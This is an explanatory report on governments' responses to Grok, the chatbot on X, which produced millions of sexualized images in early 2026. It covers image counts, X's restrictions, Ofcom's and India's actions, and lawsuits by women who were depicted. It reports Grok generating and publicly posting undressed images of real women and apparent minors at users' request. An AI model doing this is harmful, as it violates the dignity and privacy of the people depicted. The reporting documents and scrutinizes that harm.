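# How governments responded to Grok's sexual images in 2026: India, Japan, Brazil and others

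## What Grok produced and what X changed

Grok is a chatbot and image generator built into the social network X. In late December 2025 and January 2026, X users had Grok turn ordinary photographs of women, and some of children, into sexual images, which Grok's account then posted publicly. These images are sexualized deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made or AI-edited images that show a real, identifiable person in a sexual way and, if the person is an adult, without their consent. Many countries' laws treat such images of children as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even when they are made with AI.

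Governments on five continents responded to the same conduct within weeks, but in very different ways. India threatened X's legal immunity, while Japan made a request that carried no penalty. In Brazil, a lawmaker called for suspension and three agencies issued a recommendation. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines cut off access to Grok. Why the responses differed, and whether any of them worked, depends partly on what Grok did and what X had already changed when each government acted.

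X Corp ran the social network X, and xAI developed Grok. Both belonged to Elon Musk's group, and his rocket company, SpaceX, became their parent in February 2026.

### How the feature worked

The fullest description is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which draws on the companies' own submissions. People could reach Grok through a chat function inside X, a separate app and website, or the Grok account on X. When someone tagged that account in a thread, it replied in the same thread, and the reply was public by default. Images made through the other two routes reached other people only if the user shared a link.

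A stranger could tag Grok under a woman's photograph and ask it to change her clothing, and the altered picture would appear beneath her post. This happened to Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, after she posted a New Year's Eve photograph of herself with her cat. When she protested on X, other users asked for more explicit versions, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026).

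On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI added a second way to edit images with Grok, an "Edit Image" button on pictures across X, including other people's. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) noted that X did not notify people when someone edited their images and gave them no way to opt out. The button took users to Grok's own website, where they chose whether to download the result or post it, so the output was not automatically public. According to the Canadian findings, most of the trouble came from the Grok account, though the button, which early news reports often blamed, also raised the risk.

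### From May 2025 to the surge

Grok could generate images from August 2024. The public Grok account gained that ability in March 2025 and could edit photographs about a month later. Users began misusing it almost at once. On 6 May 2025 the technology site 404 Media published *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025), which reported that Kolin Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, had found users asking Grok to undress women in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* (Newcombe) reported that Grok rejected requests for full nudity but produced pictures of the women in lingerie or bikinis. Dozens of users were involved, and the practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya.

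After the 404 Media article, Grok began refusing such requests, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. Refusal was therefore technically possible in May, which makes it hard to treat December as a surprise. In August 2025 a group of civil society and child safety organizations also warned that xAI was one small step from a torrent of nonconsensual deepfakes, Reuters reported. In the meantime xAI had installed a new image model that better preserved a person's face, and had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website. In its own privacy assessment, xAI rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes as a "low" risk.

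The December wave may have started with consent. Copyleaks' *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025) traced it to adult-content creators who asked Grok for sexualized pictures of themselves as marketing. Other users then made the same requests about women who had agreed to nothing. By 28 December both companies knew of the problem and had started a crisis procedure. That day the Grok account posted an apology for a sexualized image of two girls, whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. (The chatbot generated that apology, so it is weak evidence of what anyone at xAI thought.)

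The Grok account began posting far more images after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, published in the New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, roughly fourteen times as many over the same number of days. The timing suggests that Musk's attention contributed to the increase, but other causes are possible because the edit button was a week old and the trend was already drawing complaints.

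The companies and their critics disagree about why the safeguards failed. X Corp and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately got around them. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the Paris-based nonprofit AI Forensics, says that users did not need to, because Grok complied with plain requests. Some users surely did evade the safeguards, but most of the requests that reporters and researchers collected at the time were blunt, which supports AI Forensics' account.

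### How many images

Several figures circulated in January, some of them counts and others extrapolations from a sample, but governments and newspapers often quoted them side by side as if they measured the same thing. All of them cover either the Grok account's public posts on X or the public requests sent to it, and exclude Grok's app and website.

The earliest and roughest estimate came from Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-made images. On 31 December it browsed the Grok account's public photo tab and put the rate at about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute. It called this a brief review and did not say how many images it examined.

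Reuters counted 102 attempts to have Grok put people in bikinis during one ten-minute period on 2 January. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. The count is reliable and shows that many requests failed, but it gives little indication of the total, because it covers only ten minutes of one day and most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes.

Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, found a much higher rate. She analysed what the Grok account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, against an average of 79 an hour for the five other leading sites for such content. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), which carried the Bloomberg story, adds that Oh classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualized. If 6,700 is 85% of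 the total, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour, far fewer than the Times's figure of 4.4 million in nine days, which is more than 20,000 an hour. Oh may have captured only part of the output, or Grok may have posted less than usual that day. Either way, 6,700 an hour is better read as one day's measurement than as a rate for the whole period.

Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' original study, set out to describe the images and made no estimate of their total. It gathered 20,000 images that the Grok account generated between 25 December and 1 January at the request of 8,500 users, without filtering for content. A Google vision model labelled each one, and a manual check of 100 images confirmed the main proportions. The results:

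- 53% of the images contained people in minimal attire such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.
- 6% showed public figures, so most of the people pictured were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.
- 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger.

That last figure covers apparent minors in any clothing, about 400 images. Bouchaud reviewed them by hand and found that 30 showed young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young. Bouchaud also found that in 97.5% of cases where someone tagged Grok in a reply, that person had not written the original post. The sample was not exhaustive, and Bouchaud did not claim that the findings held beyond it.

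The two largest figures are extrapolations. Conger and colleagues took their total of 4.4 million images from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualized images of women.

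The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. It used an AI model to classify a random sample of 20,000 images. Red Hot Cyber reports that the model scored 95% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed images and false alarms, and that people checked every image of a child. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 12,995 sexualized images in the sample, or 65%, and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million images to get 3,002,712. The sample also included 101 sexualized images of likely children, which CCDH scaled up to 23,338.

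Both figures are less precise than they look. Sampling error alone means the figure for children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Sampling error barely affects the 3 million total, which depends far more on the definition of a sexualized image. CCDH counted a picture as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing including swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not consider consent, so the total includes pictures that people requested of themselves. The Times counted only images of women, which helps explain why its number is lower. The CCDH and Times estimates are compatible, and both are in the millions. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

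What people made in private is largely unknown. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, but nobody has a total. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had no reliable way to break down harmful images from its app and website. X Corp reported that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. That figure reflects complaints and removals in one country, so it cannot be compared with the worldwide estimates.

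### X's changes and Musk's reactions

Musk promoted image editing with Grok on 25 December. On 2 January, as complaints spread, he posted laugh-cry emojis in reply to AI edits of famous people in bikinis. But the next day he wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. This put responsibility on the user, a position X Corp and xAI later took before the Canadian commissioner. xAI sent the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies" to reporters who wrote to it.

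The first visible restriction came on 9 January, when Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, which had been free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The companies date the change to 8 January. The separate app still generated images for nonpaying users. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics called the limit "insulting" and ineffective. The limit reduced the number of images but left the capability in place for paying customers, and AI Forensics accused X of having "monetized the restriction".

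On 14 January X announced a broader set of measures with two main parts, quoted by Kapoor (2026) in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user, paying or not. X would also geoblock (switch off by country) the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", which it did not list. The second measure therefore made protection depend on X's reading of national law, and gave governments a reason to state that their law already forbade such images.

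The announcement named the Grok account and Grok inside X. xAI later told Canada's commissioner that it had extended its safeguards to the separate app and website on the same day, but Conger and colleagues found a week after the announcement that both still produced sexual content in private. Testers soon disputed how well the limits worked on X too. The commissioner also criticised the companies for taking more than ten days to introduce the technical limits after starting their crisis procedure on 28 December.

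Also on 14 January, Musk denied knowing of any nude pictures of minors made with Grok and put the number at "literally zero", according to Reuters' *Musk claims he was unaware X chatbot Grok generated explicit images* (2026). His denial does not address the images of children in swimwear or transparent clothing that AI Forensics and CCDH included in their counts.

### The official responses in January

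Most of the legal argument concerned safe harbour, a rule that shields a platform from liability for what its users post, usually on conditions such as removing illegal material once someone reports it. Governments used several instruments against X and xAI. A notice is a formal letter that alleges breaches of existing law and demands action or a report by a deadline. In Brazil, a recommendation is a formal document stating what an authority thinks the law requires, and a company that ignores it risks orders, fines or a lawsuit. An access block is a state's instruction to internet providers to stop people in the country from reaching a service. A formal investigation is a statutory procedure that can end in a finding of breach and a penalty.

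France and India acted first, as *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January. Fortune (2026) covered the early steps in Malaysia and Brazil, and *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) recorded most of the other responses up to 16 January. The European Union's investigation followed on 26 January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

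| Date (January 2026) | Country or body | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | France | Ministers report X to prosecutors and the media regulator |
| 2 | India | IT ministry sends X a notice with a 72-hour deadline |
| 3 | Malaysia | Communications regulator says it is investigating X users and will summon the company |
| 5 | Britain | Ofcom, the media regulator, demands an explanation from X |
| 5 | Brazil | Lawmaker Erika Hilton reports Grok and X to federal prosecutors and the data protection authority |
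| 8 | European Union | Commission orders X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 9 | Japan | Cabinet Office asks X's Japanese subsidiary for improvements |
| 10 | Indonesia | Government blocks Grok, the first country to do so |
| 11 | Malaysia | Regulator blocks Grok |
| 12 | Britain | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X |
| 14 | California | Attorney general opens an investigation into xAI |
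| 15 | Canada | Privacy commissioner extends an investigation of X Corp to xAI |
| 16 | Philippines | Government blocks Grok |
| 26 | European Union | Commission announces an investigation into X |

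## The Princess of Wales and the British investigation

X users had Grok alter photographs of women, including Catherine, Princess of Wales. The BBC reported this on 5 January 2026, in an article that MyJoyOnline republished, and asked Kensington Palace, the office of the Princess and Prince William, for comment. The palace declined to comment, according to Geo News' *Kensington Palace declines to comment as Princess Kate caught in AI scandal*, which credits the Express. The altered pictures showed her in a bikini or similarly little clothing. None of these reports identifies the users who requested the pictures or gives the date they appeared.

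The Princess had been through something similar before. Lee recalled in *Kate Middleton targeted by AI-generated sexualised images created by X chatbot Grok* that a photographer with a long lens caught her sunbathing topless in France in 2012. She and her husband went to court over the published photographs and won damages.

### Did her images move the regulator?

Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who works on image-based sexual abuse, thought the British authorities had waited for a famous victim. On 8 January McGlynn (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok must stop facilitating abuse*, set out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

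1. Images of women who had not consented had circulated on X for weeks, and X had neither stopped Grok nor closed the abusers' accounts.
2. Ofcom at first only restated the existing law.
3. Ofcom announced "urgent contact" with Elon Musk's company after Grok had put the Princess in a bikini.
4. It therefore took a high-profile woman to make the authorities act.

McGlynn hedged the conclusion with "as appears to be the case". The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* later repeated the conclusion, calling the Princess's images the final straw, but added no new evidence.

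The complaint about Ofcom's first statement is justified. Dawn's *Grok AI being used to 'digitally remove women's clothing'* (2026) reports that on Friday 2 January the regulator told the BBC that technology firms must "assess the risk" of people in Britain seeing illegal content, but would not confirm whether it was investigating X or Grok. The phrase "for weeks" is harder to judge. The surge in images began on 31 December, less than a week before Ofcom contacted X, and part of that time was the New Year holiday. But some women had noticed altered pictures of themselves earlier in December, and 404 Media had described the practice the previous May.

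The order of events weakens the link between the Princess's images and Ofcom's action. The BBC article of 5 January seems to be the earliest report of the images, and it also said that Ofcom had already contacted X. Users may well have made the images some days earlier, but no public evidence shows that Ofcom knew of them when it wrote to X.

Images of children and press coverage explain the timing of Ofcom's contact with X at least as well as the Princess's case does. On the Friday, the Grok account acknowledged "isolated cases" in which users had obtained images of minors in minimal clothing. France and India acted the same day, and Malaysia followed on Saturday. Reuters' investigation had also been published by then, for example in Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos*. Ofcom contacted X on Monday, the next working day. Its statement referred to "undressed images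 of people and sexualised images of children", and Gilmour (2026), in *Ofcom makes 'urgent contact' with X*, reported the contact that day as a response to both. The statement did not mention the Princess.

That wording is not conclusive, because Ofcom would have had good reason to cite children rather than a princess, whatever had prompted it. The evidence about children was also still uncertain. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that identifies child abuse images, told the BBC it had not yet seen any Grok images that crossed the legal threshold. Ofcom's records might settle the matter, but the regulator refused a freedom of information request for them, citing a statute that forbids it to disclose what it learns about a business through its regulatory work. The refusal, dated 4 February, is in Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026).

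Fame alone had not prompted a formal investigation before. McGlynn's article mentions that Grok's video tool produced nude videos of Taylor Swift in the summer of 2025, yet Ofcom opened no formal investigation of X over Grok until January. Swift is American, which may have made her a less pressing case for a British regulator. *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, by Federica Fedorczyk of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, is more cautious. It argues that the images of minors, the image of the Princess and the sheer number of pictures together drew wide attention, and Ofcom's contact came after all three.

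On this evidence, the Princess's images probably added to the pressure, but it is unproven that they caused Ofcom to act. McGlynn's narrower complaint is stronger, because by Friday evening an adult woman had described her own case on national radio and Ofcom had offered only a general statement of the law.

### Samantha Smith, Daisy Dixon and Jess Asato

That woman was Samantha Smith, a journalist who had posted on X about a picture in which Grok put her in a bikini. Other women replied that the same had happened to them, and then users asked Grok for more pictures of her. Smith told the BBC that she felt "dehumanised and reduced into a sexual stereotype", and that the image had felt as violating as a real nude photograph would have.

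Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University, first noticed altered images of herself in December. Users had taken photographs she had posted in gym clothes and a bikini and asked Grok to change her hair or make-up, according to SpaceDaily's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026), an AFP story. Users later had Grok enlarge her breasts, widen her hips and make videos of her moving in a bikini. Columbia Gorge News dates these sexual requests to the first week of January. When she objected, users called her a hypocrite because she had once shared a holiday photograph of herself in a bikini. Grok refused one request, to place her in a "rape factory", so it had some working safeguard, though with a very high threshold.

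Dixon told The Independent that posting the pictures back to the women they showed was a "power move". The Grok account did this automatically, unlike apps that make such images privately.

Neither woman could take her case to Ofcom, because it has no power to handle individual complaints. McGlynn had warned Parliament about this in 2021, and in January she called it a huge gap in the system. A victim could report the image to X, go to the police or sue.

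Jess Asato, a member of Parliament for the governing Labour Party, sued xAI. She had condemned the practice on X on 6 January, and from about 11 January users made sexualized images of her with Grok, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). X had limited image generation to paying subscribers two days earlier, but this did not protect her. One video, made from a television interview she had given, showed a group of men assaulting her. Her lawyers say Grok added some details that no user had requested, such as the men pulling up her clothing.

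Asato filed her claim at the High Court in London on 3 June, for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. She told the Associated Press she wanted a precedent that would make companies liable for how they design AI systems (*UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company*, ABC News, 2026). She argued that Grok's later restrictions did not address her complaint, just as recalling a faulty car does nothing for someone it has already injured. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said he supported her "100%".

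Her case rests largely on Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user types a request. Her lawyers allege that the prompt allowed adult sexual content with "no restrictions" and instructed Grok to "assume good intent". She is asking for damages, deletion of every copy of the images, and an order requiring permanent technical measures to stop Grok from making more.

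xAI, which had by then become SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), denied liability in a defence dated 29 October. The company says it removed the images that broke its terms, including a video of Asato being chloroformed. It argues that reasonable viewers would see the remaining images as AI-made, "fictitious and implausible", which means that Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. It also says that it did not determine what users typed. Asato replied that the company "wants to have it both ways", since it built the model and published the results from its own account, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

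The company may be right that people reading the thread on X knew the images were fake, because the user's request was visible above Grok's reply. The argument is weaker once someone copies a picture elsewhere, and weaker still for bikini pictures, which are plausible. It also does not answer Smith's point that she felt violated even though she knew the picture was false. As of November 2026 the court had not ruled.

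### From contact to formal investigation

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave the company until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users in Britain. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called the images "absolutely appalling" and told X to deal with them urgently. Starmer said the images were unlawful and promised action. X and xAI both answered by the deadline.

On Monday 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to protect people in Britain from illegal material and children from harmful material. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine whether X had assessed the risk of users seeing illegal content, and had done so again before making significant changes to the service. It would examine whether X had taken appropriate steps to keep intimate images and CSAM from users, and had removed such material quickly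 once it knew of it. The investigation also covered age checks for pornography.

The requirement for a new risk assessment is directly relevant to Grok because xAI added the "Edit Image" button only in late December. McGlynn had argued that even the most basic assessment would have identified the danger. Outsiders could not check whether X had done one, since the Act does not require companies to publish their assessments and Parliament had rejected proposals to strengthen the rules on publication.

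X announced its broader restrictions on Grok two days after the investigation opened. Ofcom welcomed them on 15 January and said its investigation would continue. Given the timing, British pressure may have had some effect, but several other governments were pressing X in the same week.

### The offence of creating an image

Sharing an intimate image without consent, including an AI-made one, was already a crime in Britain. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had also made it a crime to create such an image or ask for one, but ministers had not brought that part into force. On 8 January, McGlynn complained that ministers would not say when they would do so. They announced the following week that they would bring it into force, and the offence took effect on 6 February. This is the clearest case of the scandal speeding up British law, but the offence came too late to apply to people who had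 only requested images during the surge in January.

The offence also does not cover everything Grok's users asked for. McGlynn explained before the offence took effect that British law treats a picture of someone in underwear as "intimate" but generally not a picture of someone in a bikini, though a bikini picture can qualify if the scene is clearly sexual. One newspaper analysis, which The Week cited, found as many as 6,000 bikini requests an hour by the end of the first week of January. Many of those would probably have been lawful even under the new rule. The government also planned to ban "nudification" tools, with prison sentences for suppliers, but in January it was unclear whether the ban would cover a general chatbot such as Grok.

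### Why Ofcom did not investigate xAI

The Online Safety Act dates from before chatbots were a major concern and covers them only in part. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it does not search the web for its answers, and it cannot produce pornography. Even when the Act does cover a chatbot, the duties on illegal content apply only to material that users share with each other or come across through a search.

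Grok's public replies on X met that test, but a picture someone made alone in the Grok app did not. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images, though it was still considering whether xAI had broken the separate rules on age checks for pornography.

Data protection law helped to fill the gap, because a photograph of an identifiable woman can be personal data whatever she is wearing. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, contacted X and xAI on 7 January, according to RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X's data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026). On 3 February the ICO (2026) opened formal investigations into whether the two companies had used people's personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had built in adequate safeguards. The inquiry covers Grok's development as well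 as its use.

### Fines and the route to a block

If Ofcom finds a breach, it can order X to take specific steps and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It must first issue a provisional decision and let the company respond. By January 2026, Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms under the Act and issued six fines, including one of £1 million to AVS Group, a pornography company.

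In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures", but it cannot block a website itself. The court may order payment providers or advertisers to withdraw from the service, or internet providers to block access to it, but only if the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in Britain. Ofcom called this a high bar and said it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression.

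On paper, a court can act faster by making an interim order before an investigation ends, if the company is probably in breach and the harm is too serious to wait. Ofcom's head of online safety, Griffiths (2026), wrote in *Online Safety Act*, a letter of 6 October to a House of Lords committee, that in practice this takes almost as much evidence as a full order. Griffiths also pointed out that Ofcom can start the process only while a service is still in breach. A company that changes its product, or switches off the offending part in Britain, removes the ground for a block even if it could easily switch that part back on.

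X announced its restrictions two days into the investigation, and if they worked, Ofcom had little basis for seeking a block. Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualized images, even when users said that the people shown had not consented. The breach may therefore have continued, but Ofcom would have had to prove it in court. Griffiths suggested that Parliament let Ofcom seek orders pre-emptively, lower the threshold for interim orders, and perhaps let the regulator demand urgent action directly. Indonesia's government did not have to persuade a judge before it blocked Grok on 10 January.

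### The investigations in December 2026

Ofcom had said in February that such investigations typically take months. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The warning applied to the industry in general and was not a finding against X.

Ofcom narrowed its investigation on 14 October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X that was meant to be behind an age check. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X corrected it at once. Ofcom then dropped the duties on children's exposure to harmful content from the investigation, without deciding whether X had met them. It kept the duties on illegal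 content, including intimate images and CSAM, and promised another update before the end of the year.

In early December the case was still open, almost eleven months after it began. Ofcom had issued no provisional decision or fine over Grok and had not announced any application for a block. The ICO also appears to have published no outcome, but this is weak evidence of how far it has got, because the ICO (2026) said at the start that it would not comment further while it investigated.

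## India: a threat to remove legal immunity

India's IT ministry wrote to X on Friday 2 January 2026, three days before Ofcom contacted the company. The ministry said X was already failing to comply with Indian law, gave it 72 hours to report what action it had taken, and warned that it could lose its legal immunity for what users post. Nine days later, Indian officials said X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts.

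### How the immunity works

India's safe harbour, set out in Section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000, protects any "intermediary". According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the term covers anyone who receives, stores or sends electronic records on another person's behalf, including telecoms operators, search engines and online marketplaces. X is a "significant social media intermediary", a platform that has extra duties because it has more than five million registered users in India.

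An intermediary keeps the immunity only if it exercises due diligence. The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules 2021, usually called the IT Rules, set out what that involves. In January 2026 X had to:

- make reasonable efforts to stop users from posting obscene, paedophilic or otherwise unlawful material;
- remove unlawful material within 36 hours of a court order or a reasoned government notice;
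- remove sexual images or impersonations of a person within 24 hours of a complaint from that person or someone acting for them;
- employ a chief compliance officer, resident in India, who is answerable in law for the company's due diligence.

The 24-hour rule expressly covers "artificially morphed images", so it applied to edited photographs before India had any rule on AI. But it applies only after a complaint, and X did not notify people when someone edited their pictures.

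If X lost its immunity, it could not rely on section 79 when someone prosecuted or sued it over a user's post. The loss would not itself bring a fine or a block. A woman might complain to the police about an image, for example, and the police might charge X as well as the user. X would cite section 79, the prosecution would answer that X had neglected its duties, and a judge would decide. Government sources gave a similar account on 7 January, when a reporter asked whether X still had its immunity. They told the news agency PTI, in a story carried by ThePrint as *Reply not adequate* (2026), that an intermediary loses the protection once a case reaches court if it failed to act after being notified or neglected its due diligence. On this account, the ministry can argue that X has forfeited its immunity but cannot cancel it by letter.

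The same sources said that the immunity belongs to intermediaries such as X, not to Grok. Whether it can cover images that Grok made is a separate question. Officials had been considering that question since at least March 2025, as Agrawal (2025) reported in *Govt 'in touch with' X over Grok's responses*.

Without the immunity, the company would face ordinary criminal law. Under the Information Technology Act, a first conviction carries up to three years in prison for publishing obscene material online, and up to five for publishing sexually explicit material or sexual material involving children. Section 85 also makes the people in charge of a company's business liable for its offence, unless they can show they did not know of it or had tried to prevent it. The compliance officer is the most exposed because, unlike Musk and the engineers who built Grok, that person is within reach of the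 Indian police. The IT Rules require the officer to live in India.

### The notice of 2 January

A complaint from Priyanka Chaturvedi, an opposition member of India's upper house, seems to have prompted the notice. On 1 January she wrote to the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, that men were using fake accounts to post women's photographs and asking Grok to "minimise their clothing and sexualise them". She said others were doing the same with pictures that women had posted themselves. She called this a breach of women's privacy and an unauthorised use of their pictures, and blamed Grok for complying with the requests, according to The Tribune's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content*.

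The ministry's letter the next day closely resembled Chaturvedi's. It repeated the distinction between fake accounts and women's own posts, but garbled it by claiming that users were misusing Grok "to create fake accounts", which the chatbot does not do. It also mentioned complaints from "parliamentary stakeholders". Chaturvedi's letter was therefore probably an immediate cause, though the ministry was already concerned about the subject and had issued a general advisory to platforms on 29 December. The ministry's letter did not identify any individual victims.

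Ajit Kumar, the ministry's joint secretary for cyber laws, signed the letter and addressed it to X's chief compliance officer in India. Its full text appears in *'Grave violation of dignity'*.

Kumar directed X to remove or disable "without delay" all unlawful content that users had already made or shared, and to preserve the evidence. The letter did not list specific posts, so X had to decide which images were unlawful. This made compliance hard to measure, although the government flagged some content to X separately.

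The most ambitious demand was that X conduct a "technical, procedural and governance-level review" of Grok. X had to examine how the chatbot processed requests, generated replies and handled images, and ensure that it did not produce or facilitate nudity, "sexualisation" or sexually explicit content "in any form whatsoever". Taken literally, this would have ended both the undressing of strangers in images on X and the "Spicy Mode" that xAI offered on Grok's website.

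X also had to enforce its own terms against the users responsible by suspending or closing their accounts. This was the easiest demand for the company to accept, because it fitted Musk's position that users were responsible and required no change to the product.

The ministry gave X 72 hours to report on the technical measures it had taken or proposed, the compliance officer's role, and the action against content and accounts. X also had to show how it was meeting a duty in India's criminal procedure code to report certain offences to the authorities. The Wire (2026) noted that failing to report could expose a platform to prosecution even outside the Information Technology Act. The ministry also demanded "ongoing, demonstrable and auditable compliance", with no end date.

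It sent copies to the home ministry and to the national commissions for women and for child rights, according to Live Law's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026).

Some trackers recorded the letter as the start of an investigation, including Digital Policy Alert in *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology opened an investigation into X* (2026). India's state broadcaster more accurately called it a notice, in News On AIR's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issues notice to X* (2026). The ministry already believed that X was not complying and wanted the company to correct this and report back. The letter did not begin a statutory procedure like the one Ofcom opened on 12 January. A notice is much quicker than an investigation, but it need not lead to a reasoned public decision on whether the company broke the law.

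### Obscenity and women's dignity

The ministry accused X of allowing obscene content and of violating the dignity of women. These complaints cover overlapping but not identical sets of images.

India's Information Technology Act treats material as obscene if it is lascivious or tends to "deprave and corrupt" its audience, whether or not the person shown consented or even exists. The law can therefore cover an explicit picture of an invented woman, or one that an adult performer asked Grok to make of herself. It is much less suited to the most common Grok pictures, which put real women in bikinis. The Supreme Court held in *Aveek Sarkar v. State of West Bengal* (2014) that even a nude photograph is not obscene merely because it shows nudity, so a swimwear picture would be hard to prosecute as obscene.

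Whether a picture violates a woman's dignity depends on what someone has done to her. Editing a stranger's photograph to put her in a bikini can violate her dignity even if an identical picture would be unremarkable in an advertisement. This was Chaturvedi's complaint, and it is closer to the harm that Samantha Smith and Daisy Dixon described in Britain. But concern for dignity gives no obvious reason to forbid explicit pictures that adults request of themselves. The ministry's version also didn't cover men, since the letter mentioned only women and children.

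The legal support for the dignity complaint was weaker. The laws the ministry cited included the Indecent Representation of Women (Prohibition) Act 1986, which covers depictions that are derogatory to women or denigrate them, but Parliament wrote it with print and advertising in mind. The ministry also cited section 66E of the Information Technology Act, which covers images of a person's "private area" published without consent. The section's definition of "private area" includes areas covered by underwear, but it is unclear whether an AI-generated body counts as the person's own.

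The letter explained why the matter was serious in terms of dignity, but its instructions to X were mostly about obscenity, and it did not use the word "consent". X could therefore have removed the explicit pictures, left up many of the bikini edits and made a reasonable argument that it had complied. This became more important on 14 January, when X promised to geoblock pictures of real people in revealing clothing only where they were illegal, because it was unclear whether the bikini edits were illegal in India.

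### X's replies and what officials said

X asked for two more days, and the ministry moved the deadline from 5 January to 5 p.m. on 7 January. In a long reply, X wrote that it respected Indian law, that India was a big market for it, and that it had strict policies on removing nonconsensual sexual images. Government sources told PTI that the reply was "certainly not adequate", though it was neither an "eyewash" nor defiant. The reply left out how much content X had removed, what it had done about the Grok images in particular, and how it would prevent more of them.

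The ministry then sent a follow-up notice. According to Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns*, X had said that it had blocked the content the government flagged and would act against accounts that prompted Grok to make nonconsensual obscene material. Officials objected that it was still largely unclear what would change in Grok itself, although the ministry had also asked about the product's design.

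Over the weekend of 10 and 11 January, Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* (2026) reported that X had blocked around 3,500 pieces of content, deleted more than 600 accounts and promised not to allow obscene images in future. Government sources said the company had "accepted its mistake" and agreed to follow Indian law.

All of this came from unnamed officials, who had an interest in showing that the notice had worked. X appears not to have published its reply or any admission. It is also unclear what mistake X reportedly admitted. X may have meant that it was slow to remove posts, or that Grok should never have made the images, which would be a far larger concession. The second reading fits poorly with the companies' statements elsewhere. In Canada they blamed "adversarial users", and xAI later denied liability to Jess Asato in London.

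The numbers are plausible but hard to interpret. The officials did not say whether "blocked" meant deleted everywhere or only hidden in India. An item may have been an image, a user's request or a whole thread. The total is far smaller than the 1.8 million sexualized images of women that the New York Times estimated worldwide. No one has published a count of the images that involved people in India, so the share of those that X removed is unknown.

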